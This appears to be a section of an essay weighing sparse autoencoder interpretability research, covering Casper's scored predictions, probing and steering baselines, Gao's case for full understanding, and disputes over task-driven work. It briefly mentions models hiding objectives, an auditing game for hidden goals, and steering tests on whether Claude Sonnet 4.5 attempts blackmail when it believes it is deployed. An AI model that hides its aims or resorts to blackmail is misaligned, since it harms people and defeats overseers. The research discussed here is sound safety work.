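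### Casper's ten predictions

Others had called for practical tests long before DeepMind's essay. Stephen Casper, a persistent critic of interpretability research on this point, cited papers going back to 2016 in *EIS XIII* (2024). On 5 May 2024, he had predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, and he checked his list against it:

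| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the text that activates a latent looks coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example demonstrates a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the latents beats standard methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its autoencoder removes unwanted abilities that the training data did not cover | 20% | No |
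| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data covered | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that the training data did not cover | 5% | No |
| The autoencoder detects anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Researchers train the model to withstand harmful changes to its latents | 10% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No |

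Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it did not do, where *p* was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The score equals the number of predictions that came true, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. This shortfall is small, since his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of the last seven predictions would come true, if they were independent.

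The pattern of results matters more than the score. The results included everything that hand-picked examples could achieve, but nothing that would have shown an advantage over other methods. Casper compared such demonstrations to searching under a streetlight, where it is easiest to look. In reply to a question about steering, he said that a proper test would start with a list of edits chosen beforehand and compare latents with other ways of making those edits.

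Casper worried about how Anthropic presented research on sparse autoencoders, though he did not think the research was misguided. He also worried about people outside the field who believed that interpretability was a solved problem. Commenters noted that the investment firm a16z had made such a claim to the UK Parliament, though they blamed the firm and not Anthropic. One commenter also defended the paper's priorities, arguing that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model, and that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but not that experiment. Outsiders later ran such comparisons, mostly on Google's open models.

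In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, people bet on whether researchers would, within a year, publicly achieve at least eight of the ten on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025. This is weak evidence about any single item, because the person who ran the market presumed the total was below eight and invited objections instead of checking each item. Two of the items also had little to do with interpretability, as Casper had pointed out.

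### Early tests that favoured the method

Researchers did test sparse autoencoders on tasks in 2024, and some of the results were encouraging. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes a steering experiment on GPT-2 XL. A single latent for anger gave a better trade-off than a steering vector from earlier work, while results for weddings were mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) used sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, where a model must supply the right name. Edits made with TopK latents were almost as good as edits made with features he had built from labels.

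The same thing happened with probing, where latents looked promising until Kantamneni and colleagues tried stronger baselines. If researchers had started testing in spring 2024, the first results might have made them more enthusiastic. Besides earlier testing, they needed strong baselines and many tasks, which take much longer to prepare than a single demonstration.

Timing also limited what outsiders could do. The broadest tests of probing and steering used Gemma Scope, which Google released only in 2024. Earlier public autoencoders covered small models such as GPT-2, and supporters could easily have dismissed a failure on one of those. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the means to test larger models sooner. In June 2024, Anthropic confirmed that gated and TopK autoencoders improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but it wanted to check that the latents had not become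 less interpretable. Even that check compared autoencoders with each other rather than with a probe.

### What a failed task can show

Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide what their results implied. By their own account, they had a method and were looking for a task that suited it. Success on one task might not extend to tasks that nobody had hand-picked, and if the method failed, the task might simply have been a poor match.

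The strength of a failure as evidence against a method depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{the method is poor})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{the method is good})}$$

The earlier example of four lost tests assumed that an autoencoder would lose with probability 0.9 if it wasn't a breakthrough and 0.5 if it was. Each loss then multiplies the odds against a breakthrough by 1.8, and four independent losses multiply them by about 10. If even an excellent autoencoder would lose eight times in ten, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, and four losses multiply the odds by only about 1.6. To choose between these assumptions, researchers need some account of how a good autoencoder would do on the task, because they can't tell from the failures alone.

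The DeepMind team had such an account, but came to doubt it afterwards. It divided what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern:

- **Noise** exists only in the particular training examples.
- **Spurious correlations** hold throughout the original data but not in other data.
- **True signal** holds in both.

Probes on several latents and probes on full activations were both almost perfect on new examples from the original data, so noise was not the problem. The latent probes must have relied more on spurious correlations, contrary to what the team expected.

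That could happen even with a perfect dictionary, because it would have latents for spurious cues too. Suppose its latent for dangerous topics fires on 80% of the harmful training prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, and its latent for instructions fires on 100% and 20% of them, respectively. The differences are 75 and 80 percentage points, so a probe allowed to use only the latent with the largest difference will detect instructions. On new data where every prompt is an instruction, it will do no better than guessing.

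To work this out, someone has to ask before the experiment how an ideal dictionary would perform. That takes a little theory, but not a definition of a feature. Without that theory, the team could not tell whether its autoencoders were bad or its task was badly chosen.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised dictionaries, which researchers build from concepts they already know a task involves. If the supervised dictionary does well and the autoencoder does badly, the task suits dictionaries and the autoencoder has learned a poor one. If both do badly, the task may be a poor choice. This control still depends on choosing the right concepts, so it cannot replace theory completely, but it takes much less work than settling what a feature is.

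Someone who needs a detector for harmful requests should use the linear probe, regardless of why the sparse autoencoder's latents failed. The reason matters to researchers deciding whether to repair the method or abandon it, and the team admitted that fundamental faults are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. An early failure at probing could also have led the field to drop sparse autoencoders before anyone had seriously tried them for discovery.

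### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) in the same month as DeepMind's essay. In it, he argues that researchers should keep the original goal of fully understanding neural networks. This was his own opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

He compares this to how programmers debug. They can print a few values at a time, and each experiment gives them a little information that may be misleading. Or they can use a debugger to look inside the program as it runs, and may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be hiding its aims.

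Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works can better judge in advance whether it will carry over to new systems. The shutdown example fits this concern, since a clearer prompt fixed the problem in Gemini but not in all other models.

Gao agrees with DeepMind that a field needs feedback, but thinks it can come from measures of understanding. One such measure would use a written explanation of a feature to predict its activations, then replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. This test would be much stricter than the usual interpretability scores. The "harmful requests" latent discussed earlier got a nearly perfect score although it missed half of those requests. Gao's test would activate the latent for the missed half too,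 as its label predicts, and this error could damage the model's performance.

His main evidence is progress on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. In 2022, researchers described a circuit for the task with the two names. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers of neurons. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

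The OpenAI team also used a slightly stricter test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. Averages taken over examples of the task still carry whatever the examples have in common, such as the fact that each sentence contains two names. The OpenAI team averaged over all the training text instead, so the replacement values carried less information about the task.

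These results are impressive, but they come from models that the team trained to be easy to interpret. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder and guesses that the technique could extend to existing models. His measures also need caution, because reconstruction and sparsity once looked like good feedback too. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the new measures as they improve on them. He adds that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to work with weaker ones.

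A commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal itself. They argued that models inherit much of the detail of the world, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even a full answer to one question would require an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. They still liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

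### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

By 2026, critics of DeepMind's approach were arguing that a field cannot easily pursue both understanding and task scores. Studying a model's internals takes far more resources than using a simple prompt. If the two compete on the same task, the field will keep only the research that beat the prompt, regardless of how much it taught anyone about the model. Researchers may then stop asking what they have learned, because the score is easier to report.

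The critics' example was the natural-language autoencoder. Its descriptions can be false, and researchers cannot trace a claim in a description to a particular part of the activation. This supports the view that a useful tool may explain little. But such tools helped an agent in the auditing game, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that they are useless for safety.

DeepMind's essay already contains the partial reply that tasks can test understanding. In the auditing game, for example, finding a model's hidden objective means answering a question about the model itself. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, and then try it. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, removing that direction should make the model comply. An explanation that leads to no such prediction is hard to distinguish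 from a plausible story.

Even these tasks are imperfect. As the team acknowledges, an investigator could succeed in the auditing game with little more than a good search. Someone can also do well on a task by making a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. But the critics' argument is strongest against tasks that test only control, such as steering, and the essay does not limit researchers to those.

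### Discoveries without a known use

A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected more broadly that people rarely know in advance how the most important discoveries will be used. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. On this view, asking researchers to justify each project by its likely impact steers them away from major advances.

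The examples are selective, because people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded and forget most of the others. Newton and Darwin also checked their theories against observations, even if they had no application in mind. Their cases are therefore evidence against requiring research to have a practical use, but not against requiring it to make a prediction that could turn out false. DeepMind accepts such predictions as proxy tasks, as long as the subject matters for its larger goal.

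The team concedes that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but believe that curiosity already draws more researchers to basic science than the results justify, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. As for persistence, the team thinks the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones".

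The strongest evidence against the team's advice comes from its own favourite example, Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it presents as exemplary task-driven work. According to Jack Lindsey, whose team did the steering, the project began with curiosity about what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Steering along several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to keep exploring to understand what was happening. Training the method to produce more blackmail would have biased the estimate they wanted of how often the model misbehaved.

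Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful along the way. DeepMind attributes his team's success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. Most researchers lack that access, which is a fair reason to give them stricter advice. But the advice then depends on a researcher's circumstances and is not a general rule about how discoveries happen.

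### How quickly researchers found the faults

Researchers who put the method first also found its faults fairly quickly. They had described absorption by the end of 2024, about a year after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. That December, Nanda (2024) gave a conference workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, on how well the method worked and its biggest problems. DeepMind changed course three months later, about 17 months after Anthropic's paper. By comparison, six years passed between the first reports of artificial neurons with several meanings and the toy models that offered an explanation. But far more people worked on interpretability by 2023, so the method was not the only reason for the faster pace.

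The method helped people find its faults, because anyone could download a dictionary and look for mistakes. The people who built the tools also found many of the faults themselves, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

Besides exposing the method's faults, the work produced dictionaries that researchers can use for discovery and led to the techniques for tracing circuits. DeepMind's own advice depends on earlier work of this kind, since what counts as a simple method depends on what a researcher already has. The team says that someone who has trained transcoders, and can trace a circuit with little effort, should treat circuit tracing as a standard tool and try it early. It still welcomes work on sparse autoencoders that starts from a task, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. Whether the field put too much effort into the method depends on what the same researchers would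 otherwise have done.
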